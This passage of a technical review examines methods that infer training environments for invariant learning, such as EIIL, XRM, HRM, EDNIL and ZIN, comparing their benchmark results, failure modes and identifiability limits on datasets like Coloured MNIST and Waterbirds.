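| Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 ± 0.6% | 68.4 ± 2.7% | 65.5 ± 2.3% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6 ± 1.3% | 67.0 ± 2.4% | 69.8 ± 2.4% |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1 ± 4.4% | 78.8 ± 1.4% | not tested |

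The last step used IRM for Coloured MNIST and Adult-Confounded, and Group DRO for the other two datasets. On Coloured MNIST, EIIL scored slightly higher than IRM with the hand-made environments, but the two ranges overlap. The experiment therefore shows that IRM can work without the given environment labels on this dataset, but not that the inferred environments are better in practice.

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. EIIL put most of the landbirds on water and most of the waterbirds on land into the same environment. It closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO with true groups, while lowering average accuracy by less than half a point. The dataset suits the method well because waterbirds make up 23% of the images with the usual background and 23% of those with the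 unusual one, so splitting the images by whether the background matches the bird gives the label balance that Chen and colleagues require.

Adult-Confounded is a version of a US census dataset in which the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. Creager and colleagues resampled it so that 94% of men and 6% of women have a high income in the training data, with the percentages swapped in the test data. They report 78.8% test accuracy for EIIL, compared with 61.3% for a method that learns to give more weight to examples with high loss. Both accuracies are optimistic because they tuned every method on the test data.

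### When the reference model learns the right feature

Everything so far assumes that ERM prefers the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this assumption by changing how often the outcome in Coloured MNIST is flipped. The usual rate is 25%, which makes shape a worse predictor than colour. With fewer flips, shape becomes the better predictor, and ERM begins to use it.

| Outcome noise | Result at test |
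|---|---|
| Above 20% | EIIL matches or beats IRM with the hand-made environments |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Below 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

Suppose noise flips the outcome in 5% of images and the reference model follows shape perfectly. Its errors are then the flipped images. Shape agrees with the outcome in every image of one environment and in none of the other, while colour agrees 85% of the time in both, as in the last row of the earlier table. Proposition 1 still applies, but with shape in the role of $z$. An invariant learner given these environments discards shape and keeps colour, which agrees with the outcome only 10% of the time at test. The change from success to failure is gradual in the experiments, probably because a real network uses some of both features.

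When Creager and colleagues replaced ERM with a hand-coded model that uses only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the fault lies in the reference model, not the later steps. But someone who can write such a model already knows the spurious feature. For other cases, Creager and colleagues suggest looking for a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the kind of shift expected at test time. If ERM shows no such drop, there is little reason to use EIIL, and it may do harm.

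EIIL's dependence on which features ERM learns removes an advantage of invariant learning. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which examines how IRM handles shortcuts in text classification, points out that IRM doesn't need the spurious feature to be easier to learn than the true one. IRM needs only a partition in which the spurious relationship varies. Learning from Failure, which reweights examples using a deliberately biased model, does need the spurious feature to be easier to learn. When EIIL supplies the partition, IRM also depends on an assumption about what the first model learns.

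### The binned version and splits by outcome

Creager and colleagues also derived a faster version for large datasets. It groups examples with similar reference predictions into bins. Within each bin, it puts all the positives in one environment and all the negatives in the other, which gives every bin the maximum sufficiency gap of 1.

This rule doesn't determine which environment receives the positives, and the choice can differ from bin to bin. A colour-based reference model has only two bins, red and green. Grouping the red positives with the green negatives gives the useful split, by whether colour predicts the outcome correctly. Grouping the positives from both bins together gives a split by outcome. Both splits have a gap of 1, but no representation can satisfy the invariance condition under the second, because one environment contains only positives and the other only negatives.

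The IRMv1 penalty does distinguish the useful split from the split by outcome. It is 1.12 for the useful split and zero for the split by outcome, because the contributions of the red and green images cancel. Creager and colleagues' proof that splitting each bin by outcome also maximises the penalty does not hold for the actual penalty, because it squares each bin's gradient separately instead of adding the gradients first. The full search therefore has some protection against splitting by outcome, which the binned rule lacks.

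A split by outcome can also arise when the method separates the examples that the reference model got right from those it got wrong. This happened on CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic comments. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model that led to the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, meaning the lowest accuracy across groups of comments that mention particular demographic identities. The chosen model gave the same prediction for every comment, so it was wrong on all the comments with the other outcome, and the two inferred environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments.

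The 67.0% in the results table is therefore the accuracy of Group DRO with the outcome as the group. Group DRO can benefit from such groups because it only works to reduce the loss on whichever outcome has the higher loss and never compares relationships between environments. The result is not evidence about whether EIIL can find hidden environments in text.

### What a good inferred partition needs

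Even a perfect split by errors can be inadequate. Chen and colleagues set two criteria for inferred groups, label balance and the strict form of exposure described earlier, which they call *falsity exposure*. They proved that splitting examples by whether the stronger of two spurious features predicts the label correctly fails the second criterion. To test this, they added a second spurious feature, a patch, to Coloured MNIST. The table gives IRM's test accuracy, which has a ceiling of 75%. For one column, they chose the training settings using validation data that resemble the training set, and for the other, they used validation data that resemble the test set.

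| Partition | Settings chosen on training-like data | Settings chosen on test-like data |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| True majority and minority groups | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL with a true spurious predictor | 61.1% | 70.2% |

EIIL's inferred environments worked almost exactly as well as the true majority and minority groups, so better detection of errors would not have helped. When settings were chosen on data resembling the training data, neither partition improved on ERM.

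Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, SCILL, which divides the data by the reference model's predictions instead of by whether they are right. It keeps splitting a group at the median prediction until the predictions no longer differ measurably between positives and negatives in the group. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same share of each outcome.

In ordinary Coloured MNIST, with a colour-based reference model, this produces one group of red images and one of green. Before weighting, $P(Y=1 \mid \text{shape}=1)$ is 0.94 among the red images and 0.35 among the green, so shape looks unstable. Giving positives and negatives equal total weight in each group brings both values to 0.75, and colour no longer predicts the label.

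The gain was smaller on real text. Chen and colleagues trained on MNLI, where models tend to judge that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words, and tested on HANS, where this shortcut fails. With settings chosen on MNLI data, accuracy was 64.9% for ERM, 65.4% for EIIL with IRM and 69.1% for SCILL with IRM, with standard deviations of up to 3 points. SCILL needed both of its steps, since accuracy was only 64.3% for SCILL without the weighting and 63.9% for EIIL with the weighting added.

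The theory behind SCILL assumes that the reference model uses only spurious features and that these are independent of the invariant features given the outcome. The MNLI experiment came close to meeting the first assumption because its reference model used hand-crafted syntactic features. If the reference were an ERM model that had learned the invariant features, SCILL would probably fail much as EIIL does.

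### Cross-Risk Minimization

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) introduces Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), a method intended to make the reference model more biased. XRM trains two networks, called twins.

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and assign one half to each twin.
2. At each training step, obtain a prediction for every example from the twin that does not train on it. With a probability that rises with the confidence of this held-out prediction, replace the example's outcome with the predicted one.
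3. Train each twin on its own half with the changed outcomes, and repeat until training converges.
4. Compare the twins' final predictions with the original outcomes. If either twin is wrong, the example goes into one environment, and otherwise into the other. This is the *cross-mistake rule*.

If the held-out prediction has confidence $p$ and there are $K$ possible outcomes, the probability of replacement in step 2 is

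$$\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

For a yes-or-no outcome this is $2p - 1$, which is 0 for a pure guess and 0.8 at 90% confidence. Suppose one twin relies on backgrounds and confidently mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. The other twin, which has this image in its half, is then trained to label it "landbird". That strengthens the link between background and outcome in its training data, so it makes more mistakes of the same kind, which the first twin then learns. Ideally, both twins end up wrong on every bird with an unusual background.

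Holding out half the data avoids the memorisation problem because, for each example, one of the twin models is never trained on it. XRM can therefore train to convergence, while EIIL has to stop its reference model early. To choose settings such as the learning rate, Pezeshki and colleagues pick the run that ends with the most changed outcomes. XRM takes about as much compute as one ERM run. On Waterbirds it took 10 minutes, compared with 20 hours for Learning to Split, another method for finding groups.

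They then trained Group DRO with three kinds of groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Outcome only | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| MetaShift (images) | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG (images) | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
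| Coloured MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

On the first four datasets, XRM averaged 80.4% and human labels 80.5%. XRM's 8-point lead over all seven comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, human labels lead by 80.1% to 79.5%. Group DRO's 10.1% on Coloured MNIST with human labels reflects the choice of learner more than the quality of the labels, since IRM reached 65.5% with the same labels. Colour is a good predictor in both hand-made environments, so Group DRO's objective does not discourage using it.

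The inferred environments worked less well with some other training methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded examples to make the groups equal in size, worst-group accuracy with XRM's environments was 77.7% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 87.1% and 71.1% with human labels.

XRM can be useful even when it does not recover the original environments. On PACS, its two environments matched the image styles fairly well for houses but not at all for dogs. CORAL, which makes the statistics of the features similar across environments, still reached 77.3% accuracy on the hardest test style with XRM's environments, close to the 77.7% with the true styles and well above the 71.6% with random environments. On DomainNet, a larger dataset with six styles, the true styles were clearly better, with an average accuracy of 42.0% against 35.9% for XRM and 31.7% for ERM.

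The twins also helped when shape was the better predictor, which is when EIIL breaks down. In a version of Coloured MNIST where shape agrees with the outcome 85% of the time and colour 75%, XRM with Group DRO reached 82% test accuracy, compared with 67% for ERM. The twins work here because colour is quicker to learn, so the first confident mistakes come from colour. XRM therefore assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn, rather than more predictive as EIIL assumes, and both methods fail when colour is the true feature.

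Wrong outcome labels may also cause problems. XRM treats confident held-out mistakes as a sign that an example belongs to a minority group, but Pezeshki and colleagues mention an earlier method that treats them as a sign that the example's outcome label is wrong. In a dataset with many wrong outcome labels, XRM's second environment could fill up with mislabelled examples, and Group DRO would then give them extra weight.

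### The need for labelled validation data

Pezeshki and colleagues object that most earlier methods for inferring environments still need human labels. These methods must stop the reference model at the right moment or otherwise limit its capacity, and users choose the setting by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with true groups. Pezeshki and colleagues report that on Waterbirds, an earlier method reached 79% with exact early stopping and 68% without it. Anyone who has such a validation set could also use it directly, for example to retrain the last layer of an ERM network on balanced groups.

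The comparison below supports the objection. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to the examples that a briefly trained ERM model gets wrong. BAM makes its first model more biased by using an extra variable for each example. Pezeshki and colleagues took the figures for EIIL, JTT and BAM from earlier publications, so the experimental conditions may differ.

| Method | Group labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
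|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | yes | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| EIIL | no | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% |
| JTT | yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| JTT | no | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% |
| BAM | no | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% |
| XRM | no | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| ERM | no | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% |

Without group labels for tuning, EIIL did worse than ERM on all three datasets. XRM and BAM both avoided this drop. With CivilComments included, BAM averaged 79.8% and XRM 80.4%, although BAM scored higher on CivilComments itself (79.3% versus 72.2%).

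Labelled validation data can also help ERM. On CivilComments, Pezeshki and colleagues raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 67.2% to 74.0% just by using group labels to choose the settings. That 6.8-point gain is larger than the 5.4 points by which EIIL beat ERM in Creager and colleagues' experiments. A comparison of methods that infer environments is therefore of little use unless every method, including ERM, had the same access to validation labels.

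XRM's selection rule needs no group labels, but the evidence that the number of changed outcomes predicts worst-group accuracy comes mainly from Waterbirds, where the true groups were available to check it. The rule can also favor a run in which the twins misclassify every example of one outcome, because such a run has many changed outcomes. Pezeshki and colleagues discard these runs by hand.

More recent studies still distinguish methods by whether they need group labels to select a model. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) focuses on methods that use no group labels in training or validation, and classifies JTT as a method that needs them for model selection. *ProME* (2026) infers its training environments without group labels, but uses a labelled validation set to choose the model, retrain its final layer and tune the regularization.

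Even a labelled validation set may be too small for this purpose. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that a shortage of minority examples made model selection unreliable. If 1,200 validation images had the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, only about 14 would show a waterbird on land. If the true accuracy on that group were 80%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, too large to distinguish most of the methods in the table.

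Environment labels can also come from a model that plays no part in the prediction task. In *Rank2Replace*, vision-language models inferred the labels. With these labels, the best of five methods that require environment labels had a mean worst-group accuracy of 61.3%, compared with 62.5% for the best method with true labels. Labels inferred this way don't depend on which feature a reference model learns first, but they can only describe differences that the vision-language model can detect.

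## Learning environments and invariant features together

EIIL and XRM infer the environments from the errors of a first model and never revise them. But the invariant learner's results could improve the partition. If you knew which features were spurious, you could divide the data so that their relation to the outcome varied as much as possible across environments. An invariant learner could find the spurious features if it had such a partition, but at the start you know neither the features nor the partition.

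Liu and colleagues describe this circularity in their paper *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM), which also contains the cats-and-dogs example. They solve it by alternating between the two problems. A rough guess at the spurious features gives rough environments, which give a better guess, and so on.

### The HRM algorithm

HRM works on measured features, such as the size of a house or its number of bedrooms, and assumes that each one is either invariant or spurious. A mask $M$ gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. The selected features are $\Phi(X) = M \odot X$ and the rejected features are $\Psi(X) = (1-M) \odot X$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The algorithm has four steps.

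1. Treat every feature as a suspect, so that $\Psi(X) = X$.
2. Divide the examples into $K$ clusters according to how the suspect features relate to the outcome.
3. Use the clusters as environments, and select the features that predict the outcome in the same way in all of them.
4. Return to step 2 with the rejected features as the new suspects, and repeat.

Ordinary clustering groups examples that look alike, whereas step 2 groups examples that follow the same rule. Each cluster $j$ has its own regression model $f_j$ and a share $q_j$ of the data. The outcomes in the cluster are assumed to scatter around the model's predictions with standard deviation $\sigma$:

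$$h_j(\psi, y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(y - f_j(\psi))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The clustering objective is the negative log-likelihood of this mixture:

$$\min_{f, q}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, h_j(\psi_i, y_i).$$

HRM minimises it by *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that example $i$ belongs to cluster $j$, which is $q_j h_j(\psi_i, y_i)$ divided by the sum of the same term over all clusters. The second refits each cluster's model and share using these probabilities as weights. If the outcome rises with a suspect feature in most of the data and falls with it in the rest, one cluster's line can slope upwards and the other's downwards, and each example tends to have a higher probability of belonging to the cluster whose line is closer. At the end, HRM draws each example's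 environment from its final probabilities.

Step 3 fits one predictor with parameters $\theta$ to all the environments:

$$\min_{\theta, \mu}\; \mathbb{E}_e\left[L^e(\theta, \mu)\right] + \lambda\, \text{trace}\left(\text{Var}_e\left(\nabla_\theta L^e\right)\right).$$

The loss $L^e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$ plus a penalty $\alpha$ for each feature in use. HRM makes the mask's entries random so that gradient descent can adjust the mask. Each entry is a Gaussian variable with a learned mean $\mu_k$, clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

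The second term is the invariance penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L^e$ determines how training on environment $e$ alone would move the parameters, and the penalty grows when these gradients differ across environments. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients average to zero. If they are also all equal, each must be zero, so no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss in any environment, to first order. IRMv1 tests this only for the overall scale of the predictions, while HRM tests it for every parameter.

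### Does each step improve the other?

The claim that the steps help each other has two halves. Environments that expose more spurious features shrink the invariance set, which helps the selection step. In the other direction, Liu and colleagues argue that removing the invariant features from the clustering pulls the environments further apart. For two environments $e$ and $e'$ and the true spurious features $\Psi^*$, they prove that

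$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(P^{e}(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P^{e'}(Y \mid X)\right) \le D_{\text{KL}}\left(P^{e}(Y \mid \Psi^*)\,\|\,P^{e'}(Y \mid \Psi^*)\right),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two distributions are.

The proof adds little to its main assumption, which is that adding the invariant features to the spurious ones improves a prediction at least as much when the predictor comes from another environment as when it comes from the same one. The two sides of the theorem's inequality differ by exactly the difference between these two improvements, so the assumption and the theorem are nearly the same statement. The assumption holds in Coloured MNIST, but the gain is small. The divergence between the hand-made environments is 0.039 nats given both shape and colour, and 0.044 given colour alone.

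HRM also assumes that the relation between the spurious features and the outcome can change arbitrarily, and that the invariant features are *sufficient*, meaning that $Y = f(\Phi^*) + \epsilon$ with noise $\epsilon$ independent of all the inputs. If sufficiency holds, the other inputs don't help predict $Y$ once the invariant features are known, so the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is the same in every environment. The first pass, which clusters on all of $X$, then has no difference to find.

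The first pass can still find a difference between environments in two cases. The cluster models may be too simple to represent $f$, so that a spurious feature can substitute for the part they miss, and how well it does so varies between environments. Sufficiency may also fail, as in Coloured MNIST, where colour helps predict the outcome even when shape is known. The first pass can then find a real difference, but without sufficiency, one of the assumptions behind HRM's optimality guarantee no longer holds.

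By the final theorem, the selection step finds the right features when given the right environments, and when given the right features, some best clustering produces environments that expose every spurious feature. The loop can therefore stay at the correct answer once it reaches it. The theorem does not guarantee that the loop will reach the correct answer, or that it cannot settle on a wrong one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the clustering converges.

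### Experiments with HRM

In the first simulation, the spurious feature is unrelated to the outcome until a selection rule removes examples. The rule keeps an example with probability $|r|^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the spurious feature and the noise-free outcome (or the negative of that outcome, if $r$ is negative). At $r = 1.9$, an example with $d = 1$ has a 4% chance of being kept. Of the 2,000 training examples, 95% come from the environment with $r = 1.9$ and 5% from one with a weak negative relation, $r = -1.1$. The ten test environments range from $r = -3$ to $r = 3$.

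The second simulation has nine invariant features and one spurious feature, which is an effect of the outcome. The spurious feature is fairly reliable in the three training environments and much noisier in the seven test environments. Both simulations use regression, and the table gives average prediction errors over ten runs.

| Method | Selection, mean over test environments | Selection, worst test environment | Effect, first training environment | Effect, last test environment |
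|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.290 | 0.689 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 | 0.075 | 1.884 |
| IRM with true labels | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.306 | 0.392 |
| HRM, one pass | 0.488 | 0.577 | 1.060 | 1.430 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.449 | 0.465 | 0.317 | 0.320 |

Repeating the procedure can correct an early mistake. In the second simulation, a single pass did worse than ERM in every environment, including the training ones, which suggests that it discarded invariant features. The full loop kept the error between 0.31 and 0.33 in all ten environments. When the simulation had five features of each kind, however, a single pass already beat ERM in the last test environment, with an error of 0.533 against 0.980.

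HRM also did slightly better than IRM with the true labels, which Liu and colleagues attribute in part to the limits of manual labels. But HRM uses a different penalty and selects individual features, which suits simulations where the features are separate. Running HRM's selection step on the true environments would have better isolated the effect of the labels.

They then used three real datasets:

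- **Car insurance:** The task was to predict who buys insurance. Liu and colleagues sampled the data so that sex predicted the outcome in training and had the opposite relation to it at test.
- **Income:** They trained on 893 people from two of ten groups defined by sex and race, and tested on all ten.
- **House prices:** They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and tested on five later periods.

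HRM had the best result in 16 of the 18 test environments. Lin and colleagues later ran their own test on house prices, training on houses built before 1950 and testing on newer ones, and found more modest results. HRM's mean squared error averaged 0.462, close to ERM's 0.476, but in the worst test period it was 0.572, compared with 0.670 for ERM. IRM, with the training data divided into decades, had an average error of 0.446 and a worst-period error of 0.682.

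### Features hidden in the raw input

HRM needs features that it can switch on and off individually, so it cannot handle images, in which shape and colour are spread over the same pixels. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead runs the loop on *neural tangent features*. For each input, these are the gradient of a network's output with respect to its initial weights, which records how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as linear regression on these features, so the loop can keep using linear models.

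Since a network can have millions of weights, KerHRM, as the method is called, first compresses these features to between 10 and 25 components. The invariant learner then finds a direction $\theta$ in this smaller space, and a penalty steers the network towards it. To obtain the suspect features for the next clustering, KerHRM removes from each example's features $\psi$ the part that lies along $\theta$:

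$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - \frac{\langle \psi, \theta \rangle}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta.$$

On a version of Coloured MNIST with 20% of the outcomes flipped, where predicting from shape alone can reach 80% accuracy, KerHRM had a test accuracy of 64.8%. A single pass reached only 29.6%, the original HRM 28.2% and ERM 10.6%. Over the iterations, the clusters came to differ more in how colour related to the outcome, and accuracy rose with that difference, as one would expect from the argument for the loop. IRM with the given environment labels reached 46.8%, well below its usual result, but it had only 2,500 images per environment and the researchers did not use test data to choose its settings.

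In a separate simulation with two true environments, the number of clusters had little effect on accuracy, which was between 67% and 70% for two to five clusters. But the clustering converged much more slowly when the number of clusters was far from the true number of environments.

### A faster loop with several heads

KerHRM is expensive for large networks and datasets. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, replace the clustering with a single network that has a shared encoder $\Psi$ and one output head $f_e$ for each environment. An example most probably belongs to the environment whose head predicts it best:

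$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\left(-\ell(f_e(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\left(-\ell(f_{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\right)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharp the assignment is. The training objective for this network has three terms. The first increases the probability of each example's most likely environment, which makes the heads differ more. The second keeps the mix of outcomes similar across environments. The third keeps the current invariant predictor's loss similar across environments, so that they differ in features the predictor does not use.

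The method, EDNIL, alternates between training this network and training an IRM predictor on the inferred environments. Early environments are often poor, so EDNIL weights each one by its *confidence*, the average probability that its assigned examples belong to it. This weighting is mild with two environments, because each example goes to the more probable one. Confidence is therefore between 0.5 and 1, and one environment can have at most twice the weight of the other.

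In the hardest Coloured MNIST test, where the ceiling was again 80%, EDNIL reached 75.2%. IRM reached the same figure when given the ideal split, which separates examples by whether colour matches the outcome, and EDNIL inferred almost the same split. EIIL reached 63.1%. KerHRM averaged 58.0%, but its results depended heavily on the random seed, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Huang and colleagues chose the settings using validation data that resembled the training data, which makes the result more convincing than one tuned on the test environment.

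### When the loop goes wrong

HRM failed in all six settings of the classification simulation in which Lin and colleagues varied how much the spurious feature's reliability differed between two environments. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of 50%, both on average and in the worst test environment. A model that used the spurious feature would have done well in some test environments and badly in others, so HRM apparently used neither the spurious feature nor the invariant one.

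Lin and colleagues do not give an explanation, but the clustering objective suggests one. It treats the outcome as a continuous quantity that scatters around a line, but here the outcome has only two values. Two flat lines, one at each value, fit every example perfectly and put the positives in one cluster and the negatives in the other. If the cluster models are linear and the features are noisy, no other pair of lines fits as well. Every useful feature looks unstable across these clusters, so a strong penalty can remove them all and leave a constant prediction.

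EDNIL's second term is meant to prevent this split. When Huang and colleagues removed the term, accuracy in the hardest test on their version of Adult-Confounded fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, close to ERM's 40.7%.

But what if the invariant relation is the one that varies most between clusters? Take Coloured MNIST reduced to its two features, with two clusters and a small $\sigma$, and suppose that the clustering avoids the split by outcome. The best solution then puts the examples that some rule predicts correctly in one cluster and those it gets wrong in the other. If a share $p$ of the examples is in the first cluster, the clustering loss is, up to a constant,

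$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest for the most accurate rule. HRM's first partition is therefore the same as the one EIIL would infer from an ideal ERM model, and it depends on which feature predicts better.

| Outcomes flipped | Most accurate rule | Colour agrees with outcome in the two clusters | Shape agrees with outcome in the two clusters | Feature selected | Suspect in next pass |
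|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | colour (85%) | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | shape | colour |
| 5% | shape (95%) | 85% and 85% | 100% and 0% | colour | shape |

In the second row, the loop makes a mistake on its first pass and never corrects it. The selection step rejects shape, the next clustering uses shape alone, and the result is the same partition as before. If the loop had started with colour as the only suspect, it would have settled on shape in both versions. The loop can therefore settle on either answer, depending on the first pass. Restarting from different clusters might find both answers, but it can't show which is right, because pooled data alone don't identify the invariant features, as Lin and colleagues prove.

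The successors have the same weakness. In the Coloured MNIST tests of KerHRM and EDNIL, the spurious feature, colour, agreed with the outcome 85% of the time, while shape agreed 80% of the time. EDNIL's third term could even make a wrong start harder to correct. Once the predictor relies on colour, the term discourages partitions in which colour's reliability varies, which are the ones that would reveal the mistake.

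According to Lin and colleagues, HRM and KerHRM implicitly assume that spurious features will differ more between clusters than causal ones. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, found related problems in graph data such as molecules, where the task is to separate an invariant part of a graph from a spurious one. Some methods create new environments by combining the supposedly invariant part of one graph with the supposedly spurious part of another. Suppose the true invariant part agrees with the outcome in 75% of graphs and the spurious part in 85%. If the method confuses the two parts, the invariant part agrees with the outcome in only 50% of the new graphs, while the spurious part still agrees in 85%, so the new data no longer contain the relationship that the learner was supposed to find. Two other methods,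 which infer environments instead of creating them, did worse than ERM in the paper's experiments.

Two 2025 papers build on the alternating approach. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* estimates stable and environmental features of graphs and infers the environments with K-means clustering. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* optimises the environment assignments together with the model when even the number of environments is unknown.

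In forecasting, the clustering can be restricted because conditions usually change gradually. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, also use one head per environment, but they encourage neighbouring time points to have similar environments. A cluster is then less likely to consist of scattered examples that merely have similar random errors. They also change the loss, because a forecast's inputs often omit important causes, such as a new epidemic or a change of policy, and sufficiency then fails. The new loss standardises the forecast and the actual values within each window before comparing them, which removes errors in level and scale that these causes may have produced.

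## Using side information when the data alone cannot decide

EIIL and HRM find the right environments only if the spurious feature differs from the invariant one in a way they can detect, usually by predicting the outcome better. Lin and colleagues proved that any method that uses only inputs and outcomes needs an assumption of this kind, because processes with different invariant features can produce the same pooled data.

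### One dataset, two processes

Their example is the pooled Coloured MNIST data, reduced to shape, colour and outcome. In the usual process, the outcome follows the shape, apart from random flips, and the colour follows the outcome. In a reversed process, the outcome follows the colour and the shape follows the outcome.

| Process | Shape agrees with outcome | Colour agrees with outcome | Invariant feature |
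|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% | shape |
| Reversed | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% | colour |

The usual and reversed processes produce the same share of images in which only the shape agrees with the outcome. In the usual process, shape agrees in 75% of images and colour disagrees in 15% on average, so the share is $0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125$. In the reversed process, colour disagrees in 15% of images and shape agrees in 75% on average, which gives the same product. The shares of the other combinations match for the same reason, so it is impossible to distinguish the two processes using pooled data, however much is collected.

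The choice between them matters in the test data, where the spurious feature agrees with the outcome in only 10% of cases. A predictor that follows shape scores 75% under the usual process and 10% under the reversed one, while a predictor that follows colour scores 10% and 85%. Mixing the two doesn't solve the problem. A rule that chooses randomly between them when shape and colour disagree, with the odds set to make its accuracy equal under both processes, scores about 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

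Environment labels remove the ambiguity because they show which agreement rate changes between environments. To confirm this, Lin and colleagues built a second version of Coloured MNIST from the reversed process.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
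| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL matched IRM on the first dataset and failed on the second. The training data have the same distribution in both, so in each case EIIL's reference model relies mostly on colour and EIIL ends up relying on shape. ERM did well on the second dataset only because colour, the stronger predictor, happened to be the invariant one there.

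Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to pooled data in general. For any such distribution, some other process produces the same data but has at least one of the original spurious features among its invariant ones. In the simplest case, the proof writes the joint distribution in a different order:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

A simulation could draw the spurious features first, then the outcome, then the invariant features. The resulting data would look exactly like the original, even though the spurious features cause the outcome in the simulation. When there are several invariant features, the proof moves one of them to the end of this order and keeps the others as causes.

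The alternative process in the theorem need not be equally plausible. A researcher may be able to rule it out by knowing how the data arose or by assuming a restrictive model, such as a linear one with a particular kind of noise. But the choice then depends on that knowledge or that model. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

### The same problem in graphs

Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result for graphs made of two pieces, one invariant and one spurious. Suppose the invariant piece disagrees with the outcome in 20% of graphs in every environment, and the spurious piece disagrees in 10% of graphs in one environment and 30% in the other. After pooling, both pieces disagree in 20% of graphs, so swapping their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. Chen and colleagues proved that for some pairs of training sets with the same pooled distribution,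 any algorithm must fail on one of the two.

Chen and colleagues then propose two assumptions meant to make learning possible without side information. The first, *variation sufficiency*, requires the relation between each spurious piece and the outcome to differ between at least two training environments. The second, *variation consistency*, requires the same piece to be the stronger predictor in every training environment. This excludes the example above, where the spurious piece is the stronger predictor in only one of the two environments.

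They write that the second assumption also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but it doesn't. The usual and the reversed process produce the same data, and colour is more reliable than shape in every environment of each, so both processes satisfy the assumption. To exclude one of them, you would need to know whether the stronger feature is the invariant one.

Their method, GALA, divides the training graphs by whether an ordinary model classifies them correctly. It then looks for the piece that graphs with the same outcome have most in common across the two sets. When the invariant piece was the stronger predictor (80% against 60%), GALA reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for ERM. When the spurious piece was stronger (90% against 70%), GALA reached 72.5% and ERM 42.7%. GALA did well in both cases, but the experiment does not test the case that the impossibility result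 concerns, because none of its four settings swaps the strengths used in another. The theorem behind GALA also assumes that the size of the invariant piece is known, which can help to tell the pieces apart.

### How ZIN learns a partition

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, instead uses side variables, written $Z$, to learn the partition. Many datasets record such variables, like the time or place of collection, alongside each example's inputs and outcome.

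A small network $\rho$ reads the side variables of example $i$ and returns its probability $\rho_k(z_i)$ of belonging to each of $K$ environments. The loss in environment $k$ weights the examples by these probabilities:

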